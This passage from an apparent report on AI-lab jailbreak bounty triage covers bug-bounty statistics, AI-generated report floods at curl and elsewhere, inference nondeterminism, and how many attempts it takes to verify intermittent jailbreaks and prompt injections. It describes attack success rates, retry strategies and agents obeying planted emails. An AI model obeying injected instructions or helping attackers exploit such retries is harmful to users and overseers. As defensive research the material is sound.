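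These pairs are weaker evidence of reviewer error than they seem. In one pair, both reports described a website weakness that can trick visitors into clicking hidden buttons. Palo Alto Software fixed it for a reporter with a reputation of 8,342, while Kubernetes, a software project, closed a near-identical report from someone with a reputation of 44. But Kubernetes said nothing sensitive could happen on the affected page, which may well have been true. The same flaw can matter on one site and not on another, and experienced reporters may be better at choosing where to look. Reputation also partly reflects reviewers' past decisions, since a resolved report adds seven points and a spam verdict takes away ten.

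The second test has a similar problem. Among the reports that RoBERTa rejected, humans had accepted 59% of those from high-reputation reporters and 31% of those from the rest. Zheng and colleagues infer that reviewers are more lenient towards people they trust. But if high-reputation reporters submit better reports, a model given only the text will mistakenly reject more of their good ones, and fair reviewers would produce the same gap. Reviewers probably have some such bias, but neither test shows how large it is.

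A reporter's reputation helps predict whether their reports are valid. On HackerOne in 2015, the top 10% of researchers found 80% of the valid flaws, while the bottom half submitted nearly 60% of the invalid reports. The platform began scoring reporters and later limited how many reports low scorers could send, and the share of reports leading to a fix rose from 14% to 23%. HackerOne now also lets programmes refuse reports from people below a chosen score. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016) model such filters mathematically in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* and warn that strict ones also lose valid reports.

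That loss could be serious for a lab, because a first-time reporter may have found a universal jailbreak. A sensible compromise is to let a reporter's record affect how soon someone reads the report but, with almost no extra effort, hide the reporter's name from whoever decides whether the jailbreak works.

### Reports that nobody could reproduce

Ordinary bug trackers, where users and developers report any kind of fault, provide the best evidence on failed reproduction. In *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports*, Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah (2014) examined 188,319 reports from six software projects, after removing duplicates and reports that developers had marked invalid. Developers had at some point labelled 32,124 of them (17%) as non-reproducible. These reports stayed active for a median of 154 days, compared with 40 days for other reports.

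Only 3% of the non-reproducible reports were later marked "fixed". The researchers read 120 of those and found that about two-thirds had led to a code change. So developers eventually reproduced and fixed about 2% of the reports they had marked non-reproducible. A manager might conclude that non-reproducible reports aren't worth pursuing.

But the 2% greatly understates how many of the reports were true. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues also sorted 1,643 non-reproducible reports by cause:

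| Why developers couldn't reproduce the bug | Share |
|---|---|
| Work on another bug had already fixed it | 45% |
| The reporter's set-up was different | 24% |
| The report lacked details | 14% |
| The software was working as intended | 12% |
| The bug appeared only intermittently | 3% |
| Other | 2% |

In nearly half the cases, the bug had probably been real but was gone by the time anyone looked. Developers often used the label because their system had no better one for a bug that had disappeared without a dedicated fix. A lab that retrains its models and adjusts its classifiers would be wise to have a separate label for jailbreaks that disappear this way. Otherwise, its records will treat reports that were correct when submitted as mistakes.

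Effort seems to matter too. In the one commercial project, developers labelled only 4% of reports non-reproducible, and 17% of those were later marked "fixed". In the five open-source projects, developers labelled 11% to 28% of reports non-reproducible, and a far smaller share of those were later fixed. The researchers suggest that the company had more at stake and tried harder, though some of its reports also came from its own testers, who presumably wrote better ones.

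Giving up on a report too early can leave a real flaw unfixed. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues recount how a man told Facebook that anyone could post on other users' walls. Staff replied that his report lacked the technical detail they needed to reproduce the problem. He then exposed the flaw publicly. At Firefox, if no second user confirmed a bug within three months, an automated system warned that it would close the report after two more weeks. That rule would be especially bad for jailbreaks, because a reporter who respects an embargo can't look for a second user to confirm the problem.

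The 3% for intermittent bugs is the figure least likely to hold for AI. In these projects, a developer who failed to reproduce a bug could reasonably suspect a missing detail or a different set-up before blaming chance. *Why are Some Bugs Non-Reproducible?* (Rahman, Khomh and Castelluccio, 2021) identified 11 factors that contributed to non-reproducibility in 576 reports from Firefox and Eclipse, a programming tool, and recommended a sandbox in which developers could recreate the reporter's conditions. A lab can recreate those conditions with a saved model version and the original settings, but the model may still refuse by chance.

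### When two reports describe the same flaw

Duplicates were the largest category in Bugcrowd's public programmes. Usually, the first person to report a reproducible, fixable flaw gets the reward, and later reports of the same flaw count as duplicates. In its statistics, HackerOne counts a duplicate report of a real flaw as partly useful and a duplicate of an invalid report as invalid.

Paying only the first reporter encourages people to submit in a hurry. In *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification*, O'Hare and Shepherd (2020) describe how someone can submit a thorough report and get nothing because another person has already reported the same flaw in little detail and the company is still waiting for more information. They contrast this with ordinary bug tracking, where developers welcome extra reports of a known bug. They propose paying other vetted hackers to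 reproduce each finding, which would save staff time but let more people see an unfixed flaw. That risk would rule the idea out for jailbreaks related to biological weapons.

In software, staff can usually tell whether two reports concern the same flaw by tracing both to the code. If one repair removes both problems, the reports are duplicates. A jailbreak has no faulty line of code to trace. Matching the wording of prompts is unreliable because two reporters may use the same trick in completely different words. Matching the harmful answers is also unreliable, since unrelated methods may produce the same answer and blocking one leaves the other working. Software that compares reports by meaning, as the experts consulted by Longpre and colleagues suggested, can find similar reports, but it can't tell whether the same fix will work for them.

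A lab could instead fix the first jailbreak and then rerun the second. If the second had worked three times in ten and now works once in a hundred, it is reasonable to treat the two as one problem. If it still works twice in ten, the two at most overlap, and the lab needs more attempts to be sure anything has changed. Even a large drop can mislead, because a broad new classifier may block several unrelated jailbreaks at once. The test also comes too late to decide who reported the flaw first, so a lab that pays rewards needs a separate rule, such as paying for a later report if it extends a known technique to a new kind of harm.

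A reviewer can mistakenly reject a universal jailbreak by hastily closing the report as a duplicate because it resembles a narrower one. For example, one person might report that a certain framing gets a model to write one kind of attack code, and a month later another might report that a variation works on almost every harmful request.

Duplicates are also more useful to a lab than to a software company. If two people find the same jailbreak independently, attackers can probably find it too, which should raise its severity. The second report also adds more attempts, which helps when a jailbreak works only sometimes. If the lab got five refusals from the first researcher's prompt and a second researcher then reports four successes in twenty, the lab should reopen the case. It should first check whether the second researcher copied the prompt from social media, though even that would show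 that the technique was spreading. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* notes that software developers fix many flaws without a public report, so someone can use AI to present an old fix as a new discovery, with no public record to contradict it. Labs also change their safeguards without announcing it, so such claims can be checked only against their internal records.

### Which lessons carry over to jailbreaks

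The reasons for closing a software report mostly have counterparts for jailbreaks, but some are much harder to apply.

| Reason for closing | Software bug | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | Wrong product or an excluded type of flaw | Much the same, if the policy is specific |
| No real impact | The reporter shows no route to harm | Someone must judge how useful the output is |
| Intended behaviour | The design often settles it | Often disputed |
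| Not reproducible | Usually a different set-up or missing details | May be chance, so one refusal isn't enough |
| Already fixed | Staff can test the old version | The lab must have kept the old model and classifiers |
| Duplicate | One repair removes both | Two jailbreaks may partly overlap |

The percentages from software bug bounties apply to jailbreak reports much less well than the habits do, because the percentages depend on who may submit, what the programme pays and how hard staff try. A lab has no reason to expect 18% of its jailbreak reports to be valid because Bugcrowd's were, or a 2% recovery rate among the ones it couldn't reproduce.

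A lab could measure its own errors fairly easily by giving a random sample of closed reports to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first decision or the reporter's name and has enough time to run each jailbreak repeatedly. If 2% of rejections were wrong, a sample of 200 rejections would include about four errors; if 10% were wrong, it would include about twenty. None of these software studies did this, so they contain plenty of data on what reviewers decided but little on how often they were right.

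## Report volume in software projects since AI-written submissions

Most bounty records date from before AI made reports easy to write. The fullest account of how this change affects the people who read the reports comes from Daniel Stenberg, the founder and leader of the data-transfer tool curl, who blogs about the project's security reports in unusual detail.

### What happened to curl

The curl project started paying people to report vulnerabilities in April 2019, and for a long time about one report in six described a real vulnerability. According to *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026), AI-generated reports had pushed that share down to about one in twenty by July 2025. Curl stopped paying on 31 January 2026, which Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, called an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

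Fewer reports came in for a few weeks. In March they began arriving faster than ever, but they were much better. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15–16% in April, at least as high as in 2024. By May, as Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026), curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate and twice the 2025 rate. These ratios give a rough picture of the change, starting from 100 reports in 2024:

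| | 2024 | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports over the same length of time | 100 | 225 | 450 |
| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 16 | 11 | 72 |
| All other reports | 84 | 214 | 378 |

In 2026 the curl team had more than four times as many real vulnerabilities to deal with as in 2024, and more reports of other kinds than in 2025, when the junk was at its worst, even though the percentages were back to normal. Stenberg nevertheless considers the junk gone, because many of those other reports are now useful. According to his blog's running page, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, about 43% of reports in 2026 described ordinary bugs, which are worth fixing even though they aren't security holes. In October he described the new problem as "high volume, high quality".

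A report of a real vulnerability takes more work to handle than a bogus one. Stenberg has to check the claim, judge its severity, write a patch, find out when the bug entered the code, write a public advisory and correspond with the reporter. In April he thought curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, but by mid-November the team had confirmed 81. The maintainers were so worn out that they took no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg (2026) wrote afterwards that the break had gone fine, with no emergencies, but that nobody yet knew whether attackers had benefited.

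On 15 September, six weeks after curl reopened to vulnerability reports following a pause in July, a researcher at Anthropic reported one of the project's worst flaws in a long time. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. The report included a complete working demonstration, and the team confirmed the flaw within hours. They brought the next release forward by two weeks to fix it, and fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities in the same version. If the researcher had tried to report the flaw during the pause, she would have had to wait until August.

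Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public and only more serious ones in private. Stenberg doesn't expect this to reduce the work per report, but he hopes more people will share the work, and he accepts that attackers will get slightly more time to exploit minor flaws. A lab would have trouble copying this because anyone could immediately paste a published jailbreak into the chatbot. The lab could still publish jailbreaks that give attackers nothing new.

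### Bug reports from 101 projects

Curl is unusually prominent, so it may not be typical. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, studied 120,918 bug reports filed with 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. They chose 100 popular GitHub projects at random and added the Linux kernel. A language model labelled each report for signs of AI use, completeness, and whether the maintainers had confirmed the bug. A second model repeated the labelling, and three human reviewers settled the disagreements.

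In one study, AI was involved in 0.7% of reports in 2024 and 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The true share is probably higher, since AI use was counted only if somebody mentioned or suspected it. The total number of reports stayed fairly stable, so AI doesn't flood every project. The reports studied came mostly from public lists of everyday faults, where a typical AI user has run into a problem with the software and asks a model to help explain it. Stenberg says that all of the hundreds of vulnerability reports curl has received in recent months involved AI.

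Liu and colleagues rated half of the AI-involved reports as highly complete, compared with a third of the others. But among reports that maintainers had ruled on, those involving AI were no more likely to be valid than others from the same project and period. Complete reports are still generally more likely to be right than incomplete ones, but AI can evidently make a report more complete without making it more accurate.

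What people had used AI for mattered more. Liu and colleagues compared reports with definite verdicts, adjusting for the project, the period, the completeness of the report and how the bug was found. The odds of being valid were 2.25 times as high when AI had helped reproduce the bug, and 1.42 times as high when it had helped diagnose the cause. For help with writing the report, the ratio was 1.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from no difference. If a report otherwise had an even chance of being valid, help with reproduction would correspond to a 69% chance, and help with diagnosis to 59%. The 69% figure is imprecise, since anything from 54% to 81% would fit the data.

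These are associations, and using AI to reproduce a bug may not itself improve a report. Careful people may be more likely to test their claims, and a real bug is easier to reproduce than an imaginary one. Some reporters presumably tried to reproduce a bug, failed, and never sent the report. The reason hardly matters to a triage team as long as the association holds. But if a lab started requiring evidence of reproduction, careless reporters would ask their AI to produce some, and the association would probably weaken.

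Liu and colleagues also measured how often maintainers rejected reproducers, the inputs or test programs that are supposed to trigger a bug. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of the reproducers that AI had clearly made and 5.1% of the others. The first figure represents only eight of 34 reproducers, so the true rate could easily be anywhere between 11% and 40%. Maintainers rejected technical claims much more often, turning down 59% of those that AI had clearly written and 55% of the others. Even in valid reports, about a third of the technical claims were wrong or needed correcting. A reporter can therefore be right that something is broken but wrong about why, and the reproducer is usually more reliable than the explanation.

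The study also suggests that projects may be rejecting valid reports. Maintainers replied to fewer than one in five reports of AI-discovered bugs within 30 days. Of the 160 reports closed within 90 days, 96 never got a clear verdict, and 71 of those 96 had no comments. Liu and colleagues suspect that maintainers see little reason to investigate a theoretical flaw when no user has complained and there may be no human to answer questions. Some of these bugs were surely real, but the records don't show how many.

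### Two programmes that stopped taking reports

Two large bounty programmes for open-source software suspended submissions in 2026, for different reasons. The Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne runs with pooled donations, stopped taking new submissions on 27 March. HackerOne said "the balance between findings and remediation capacity in open source has substantively shifted", meaning that people were finding flaws faster than projects could fix them. The programme paid only for flaws that a project had already confirmed, fixed and made public, so junk reports can't have been its main problem. Projects that relied on it lost their reward money. Node.js, widely used software for running web applications, still accepts reports but no longer pays for them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

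Google's programme for its open-source software paused product vulnerability submissions on 1 October. According to a headline on the page of ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Three weeks later, Stenberg wrote that the junk was practically gone. These accounts seem to conflict, but Google and curl may have been getting similar reports. About 84% of curl's reports weren't vulnerabilities, and a bounty programme could fairly call all of those invalid, including the useful ones about ordinary bugs. Google was also still offering money, which may have attracted people who wouldn't have bothered with curl. Without a breakdown of Google's rejections, it's hard to say which explanation matters more.

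### What each filter does to good reports

Ending payment is the most drastic filter short of closing to reports, and curl's experience shows that a project can still receive good reports without paying for them. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*, noted that no reporter had questioned the lack of a reward, and the number of confirmed vulnerabilities then rose to a record. It is much less clear that ending payment got rid of the bad reports. The project moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, suspected that the move partly explained why few reports came in during February. He returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards, and received a flood of reports. In April, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend. Those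 projects are unlikely to have all just ended a bounty, so better AI models probably explain most of the improvement.

A lab that stopped paying for reports might lose more good ones than curl did. Someone can now search curl's public code for flaws by giving an AI agent a few instructions, while a universal jailbreak for biological threats may take an expert weeks. Unpaid reporters also like credit. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, has suspended payments too, but heise online's *Due to AI* says it still names reporters when it publishes a valid flaw. A lab that dropped its rewards but kept an indefinite NDA would offer neither money nor credit.

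The case for requiring a working demonstration is stronger, though nobody has tested it properly. Liu and colleagues tried their own advice by submitting 53 reports of bugs that AI had found. Each report included a minimal reproducer that a person had rerun on the latest version, and a named person answered questions. Maintainers confirmed 37 and rejected two, and most of the rest were still awaiting a verdict. In the main study, maintainers had confirmed only about a quarter of AI-discovered bugs. But all 53 bugs were found by fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes. Such bugs come with a demonstration and have a high confirmation rate anyway. The trial also had no comparison group of similar bugs reported without reproducers.

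Google had less success with requiring proof. In March its open-source programme announced that it would require stronger proof for certain tiers, such as a reproduction in its own automated testing system or a fix that the project had already adopted, according to Briefly's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*. Seven months later the programme stopped accepting product reports anyway. The rule may have been too narrow, or people may have ignored it. Even with such a rule, someone still has to open a report to check the proof.

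A demonstration is also useful only if the recipient can run it. Nextcloud asks reporters to check their findings by hand and prove them with screenshots, but Afroz and colleagues found a mentor who had received AI-generated screenshots of a program interface that didn't exist. A screenshot of a chatbot's harmful answer would be even easier to fake. Stenberg says that making a real reproducer used to be a really complicated part of a reporter's job and now takes "a prompt or two". A working reproducer is therefore weaker evidence of the reporter's skill than it once was, but it still shows that the bug exists.

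Reputation thresholds have the best supporting data, which comes from HackerOne's scoring of its reporters, but that data doesn't cover the good reports that the thresholds kept out. Afroz and colleagues give a reason to worry about newcomers. They compared 294 open-source projects in 2025 with a forecast based on earlier years, and found that the share of one-time contributors' code changes that projects accepted was 18% lower than forecast. Newcomers may have been sending worse work, or tired maintainers may have become less willing to look at it. The data can't separate these explanations, and a reputation threshold would treat newcomers who send good work the same as those who send bad work.

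Nobody seems to have measured the effect of rate limits on security reports. Stenberg would like a platform that lets him cap how many reports someone can send and turn away very new accounts, but he gives no results. His records suggest that a flat cap could do real damage. Aisle, a company that searches code with AI, has found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or individual. In the autumn of 2025, two AI tools, one of them Aisle's, produced a list of 809 possible problems, and about 15% proved real, as Stenberg (2025) wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. That is around 120 fixes from two sources. With a limit of one report a week, a team like that would need years to report its findings, while the limit would barely affect a large number of careless reporters who each send one bad report. A cap that applies to new reporters and rises as their reports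 prove valid makes more sense.

Requiring reporters to disclose their use of AI is probably the weakest filter. Liu and colleagues recommend disclosure, mainly so that maintainers know which claims a person has checked, but they didn't test whether it helps. If nearly every report involves AI, staff learn almost nothing from the disclosure. The rule may also penalise honest reporters, given how rarely maintainers replied about bugs that AI had discovered. Labs would learn more by asking on the jailbreak form whether a person has run the prompt and read the output.

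### When most of the reports are good

The main lesson from curl for AI labs is that better reports can make triage harder. A lab that buys software to reject a flood of nonsense may then find that it has hundreds of genuine jailbreaks and too few people to test, grade and fix them. Afroz and colleagues describe how overwhelmed projects tend to resort to easy defences such as closing channels and blocking newcomers. These save reviewers' time but don't reduce a backlog of real flaws, and they may keep out people who have found the most serious one.

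Labs have some advantages over curl. They can hire staff more easily than a project without a parent company, and one new classifier may block many jailbreaks, whereas most software bugs need their own patch. But a lab can't ship a new classifier for every valid report, because each one may also block harmless requests.

A lab will also need a category for findings that are true but minor. In November Anthropic's scanning service for open-source code sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers accepted five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs at all, and in the last case the proposed fix would have created the flaw the report described. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. The number accepted was low partly because the maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity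 flaw. If a lab tightens its own standards in the same way, it should record the date so that it can explain any resulting drop in its share of valid reports.

Jailbreak reporters could produce a similar volume of reports, since an AI agent can try thousands of prompts and write up every one that gets past a classifier. Many of these would be minor jailbreaks that only reach into the safety margin. A lab can handle them in batches once someone has checked that none unlocks anything dangerous.

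When deciding what to read first, staff should give much more weight to a runnable prompt than to a long explanation of why it works. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports are now repetitive and hundreds of lines long, and he prefers a short human-written paragraph followed by the full report. For a jailbreak, that would mean a sentence or two on what the model did, then the prompt and the test details. The reporter needn't attach the whole harmful answer, because the lab can generate it from the prompt, and omitting it leaves fewer copies of dangerous instructions.

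Closing every report that lacks these details would be a mistake, because someone may have seen a serious jailbreak once and lost the conversation. Staff can put reports with a runnable prompt at the front of the queue and ask the other reporters for what is missing.

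## Repeated tests: verifying a jailbreak that works only some of the time

With a runnable prompt, staff know what to test but not how many times to test it. The hypothetical researcher says her framing gets attack code out of a chatbot about three times in ten. If staff run her prompt and the model refuses, she may be wrong, but there are several other possible explanations, most of them unrelated to how well she wrote her report.

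### Why a true report can fail on replay

The simplest explanation for a jailbreak that works only some of the time is chance, because a model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, weighted by probability. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely one.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the first word of the reply determines whether the model refuses or answers. The model assigns a 70% probability to a word that begins a refusal and 30% to one that begins an answer. At temperature 1, the jailbreak works 30% of the time. At 0.5, it works about 16% of the time, because halving the temperature squares the odds. At 0, it never works. Staff who test at temperature 0 because they want consistent results would see only refusals and might conclude that the researcher made up the report.

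Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee consistent results either. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports that sending one harmless request to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

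The cause is rounding. Computers round off as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and the answers diverge from there.

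Some developer interfaces let users fix the seed, the number that determines the random picks. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, this controls the picks but not the rounding. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) found occasional differences in outputs from OpenAI's interface even with fixed seeds, concentrated at a few positions in the text. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these numerical effects are negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where a jailbreak that works only sometimes is likely to fall. Rounding still changes the probabilities only slightly, so unless someone set the temperature to 0, the random picks are more likely to be why a replay failed.

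A lab can remove the rounding differences on its own servers. With modified software, Thinking Machines Lab got the same answer all 1,000 times, although a speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. Deterministic runs help engineers examine a particular failure, but they can't show how often it happens, because 300 runs with the same seed would all give the same result.

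Staff may also be testing a different product from the one in the report. Longpre and colleagues note that people can use Claude through a website, a developer's interface or another company's app, and in different modes, such as extended thinking. Results can vary widely between these setups. VentureBeat reports that all 200 prompt injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, failed in a restricted coding environment. In a system with a graphical interface and extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. A lab that tested the wrong product could see 200 attempts fail and reject a true report.

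The model's reply depends on the whole conversation, along with any saved memories and custom instructions. If staff paste only the researcher's last message into a new chat, they are testing a different input.

Finally, the lab may have changed the model or its classifiers since she reported the jailbreak. Even retraining that had nothing to do with safety could stop one prompt from working and make another start working, since *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that models trained the same way are vulnerable to different prompts.

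### How much refusals vary from run to run

The most direct measurement comes from *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025, revised October 2026). Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to each of four small open models 20 times, using four temperatures and five seeds. Another model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got different labels on different runs. The range was 5% to 12% among runs at temperature 0 and 13% to 24% among runs at temperature 1.

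Many of these changes were minor. When partial answers counted as refusals, the average share of requests with changing labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Requests for copyrighted text were much less stable than any others, and at temperature 0 some of the changes came from the judge labelling identical replies differently. Larsen also tested plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks, on models much smaller than those labs usually get reports about. The study is good evidence that models can comply intermittently at fixed settings, but it can't show how common this is in the newest models.

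Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt, because the majority label from three runs matches the majority label from all 20 about 95% of the time. This rule is reasonable for a benchmark but would be bad for triage. If a jailbreak works three times in ten, the majority label is "refuse", so staff would reject a true report even when the test identified the majority correctly.

Averages vary less from run to run than individual results do. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) compared three runs of its safety tests for AI agents, and in 27 of 30 risk categories the number of successful attacks varied by at most one. A lab can therefore put some trust in a benchmark score from a single run, but it should put less in a single run of one reported prompt.

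### How many attempts are enough

If a jailbreak has success rate p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1−p)^n. At the researcher's claimed 30%, ten refusals in a row would happen about 3% of the time. For a 95% chance of at least one success, staff need enough attempts to bring (1−p)^n down to 0.05. The table gives the number of attempts for three levels of certainty.

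| True success rate | 80% chance of a success | 95% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 30% | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| 10% | 16 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 32 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 161 | 299 | 459 |

A lab can use the same formula when every attempt is refused. If n attempts all fail, the highest success rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the p for which (1−p)^n = 0.05, which is close to 3/n when p is small. Thirty refusals therefore rule out success rates above roughly 10%, and 300 rule out rates above roughly 1%, but no number of refusals can prove that the rate is zero.

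The bound also applies only to attempts like those already made. After 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection, the 3/n bound is 0.05%, but Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, warned that the failures didn't guarantee safety against a more sophisticated attacker.

The researcher's own 30% figure is uncertain too. Three successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%, so her result is reasonably compatible with any true rate in that range. With 30 successes in 100, the interval would be 21% to 40%. If staff take her 30% at face value, they will expect nine attempts to give them a 95% chance of at least one success, but they would need 42 if the true rate is 7%.

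Her figure may also be too high because of how she chose the prompt. If she has an AI agent try 100 variations of a prompt ten times each, and every variation truly works 5% of the time, there is a 69% chance that at least one succeeds three or more times. If she reports only that one, she is describing a real jailbreak but greatly overstating its success rate. The lab should ask how many variations she tried and estimate the rate using only new attempts.

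Stopping early causes a similar error. Staff who only want to know whether a jailbreak can ever work can stop at the first confirmed success, but they shouldn't calculate a success rate from that run. For a jailbreak that works 10% of the time, dividing one success by the number of attempts it took gives 26% on average, because lucky early successes produce very high estimates. To measure the rate, staff should fix the number of attempts beforehand and complete them all.

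A "30% success rate" might mean that one request works on three attempts out of ten, or that three requests out of ten work every time and the other seven never do. For *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers sent a model 50 requests 100 times each, then scored each request as a single success or failure. A request that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, so this method could give it the same score as one that always works. Staff need to know which request the reporting researcher used and how many times she sent it.

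### When attempts aren't independent

All these calculations assume that one attempt doesn't affect the next. If the lab's monitoring flags a test account after the first harmful request and applies stricter filters, the next 29 refusals are very little evidence that the jailbreak doesn't work. Earlier attempts also affect later ones in the same conversation, or through saved memories. A server might return a stored copy of an earlier answer instead of generating a new one.

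Statisticians allow for such clustering by reducing the effective number of attempts. Suppose staff make 30 attempts, ten from each of three accounts, and the results within an account have a correlation of 0.2. Dividing 30 by 1 + (10−1) × 0.2 gives about 11, so the 30 attempts provide about as much information as 11 independent ones. Making one attempt from each of 30 accounts would avoid this particular loss.

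The loss can be small in good conditions. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), which tested prompt injections on open models, found that the results varied 1.24 times as much as independent attempts would. At that ratio, 30 attempts provide about as much information as 24 independent ones. The researchers estimated that an attacker who tried different prompts would have a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, compared with 93.6% for one who kept resending the same prompt.

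On a harder target, the formula can fail badly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from Gray Swan, a security firm. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Probably some targets were easy to break and others hardly ever broke. A lab therefore has to measure a persistent attacker's success rate directly instead of calculating it from the average rate for single attempts.

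### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI requires a third-party prompt injection to work at least 50% of the time to qualify for its public safety bounty. The rule doesn't apply to jailbreaks, which that programme excludes. Its announcement doesn't give a number of attempts, and a true rate of 50% is hard to distinguish from 40% or 60% with only a few. This is how often an injection would pass if staff required successes on at least half of the attempts:

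| True success rate | Passes with 10 attempts | Passes with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |
| 70% | 95% | over 99.9% |

With ten attempts, an injection that truly works 40% of the time passes more than a third of the time, and one that works 60% of the time fails about one time in six. With 100 attempts, both errors fall to 3% or less. Reporters can also exploit the rule without lying. If a reporter checks her success rate after every attempt and can stop whenever she likes, an injection with a true rate of 40% has an 80% chance of reaching 50% at some point, often on the first attempt. OpenAI could prevent this by specifying the number of attempts.

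The programme also requires issues to be "consistently reproducible", according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. If a reviewer took that to mean success on every replay, it would be much stricter than 50%. *DUMA-Bench* (2026) estimates the chance that k trials all succeed, given c successes in n trials, by dividing the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k from all n. For five successes in ten trials and three replays, that is 10/120, or about 8%. The reviewer would therefore nearly always reject the report, even though, by the same reasoning, an attacker would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

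*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the 50% requirement much too high. It argues that a flaw can do great harm even if it works in only one scenario, and that terrorists trying to build a weapon would need only one successful jailbreak. It suggests a much lower threshold, or perhaps a single success. The post also quotes a more lenient part of OpenAI's rules, which "accept partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", though the researcher must show that the result wasn't a fluke.

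That exception answers much of the criticism if reviewers use it. Three logged successes in 100 attempts should be enough to show that an injection is not a fluke, though its true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%. But outsiders can't tell how OpenAI applies the exception. When the post appeared, the programme had rewarded only six reports, and its average payout over the previous three months was $250. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The post's author thinks the likeliest reason for so few rewards is that OpenAI's systems were already mostly robust. Six rewards are weak evidence about whether the threshold is too strict.

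The terrorism example also concerns a jailbreak, so it's only a reason not to apply the rule to jailbreaks. A better objection to the rule itself is that an attacker using prompt injection may get only one chance per victim but can easily target many people. If someone sends a malicious email to 1,000 people whose AI agents each have a 1% chance of obeying it, about ten agents will.

There is still a fair case for requiring a minimum success rate. Confirming an injection that works 1% of the time can take 300 runs of an agent in a realistic set-up, and paying for every rare failure would encourage people to submit many of them. A 50% rule is a sensible way to decide which ordinary findings earn a routine reward, but a poor way to decide which reports deserve any attention, because severity and the number of possible victims can easily matter more than the rate.

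OpenAI's private biology bounties test jailbreaks with a fixed challenge. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) required a single prompt to clear ten questions. The later GPT-5.5 version was similar but required five. If each question gets only one attempt and the prompt works on each 90% of the time, it will clear all ten on only 35% of runs. The challenge is a good test for a reliable universal jailbreak, but a lab shouldn't treat failing it as proof that a jailbreak is harmless.

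### Attackers who can retry and attackers who can't

A success rate of 1% is little protection when attempts are free and unlimited, since someone who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Larsen calculated the expected number of attempts needed to succeed for the 454 combinations of request and model that had produced at least one full compliance, and the median was two. This median leaves out requests that work too rarely to succeed in 20 attempts, so it describes the easy cases.

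If an attacker has only one attempt, the chance of a successful attack is just the jailbreak's success rate per attempt. For example, an attacker might plant one message for one company's AI agent and expect staff to notice anything odd. An injection that works 1% of the time would then have a 99% chance of failing.

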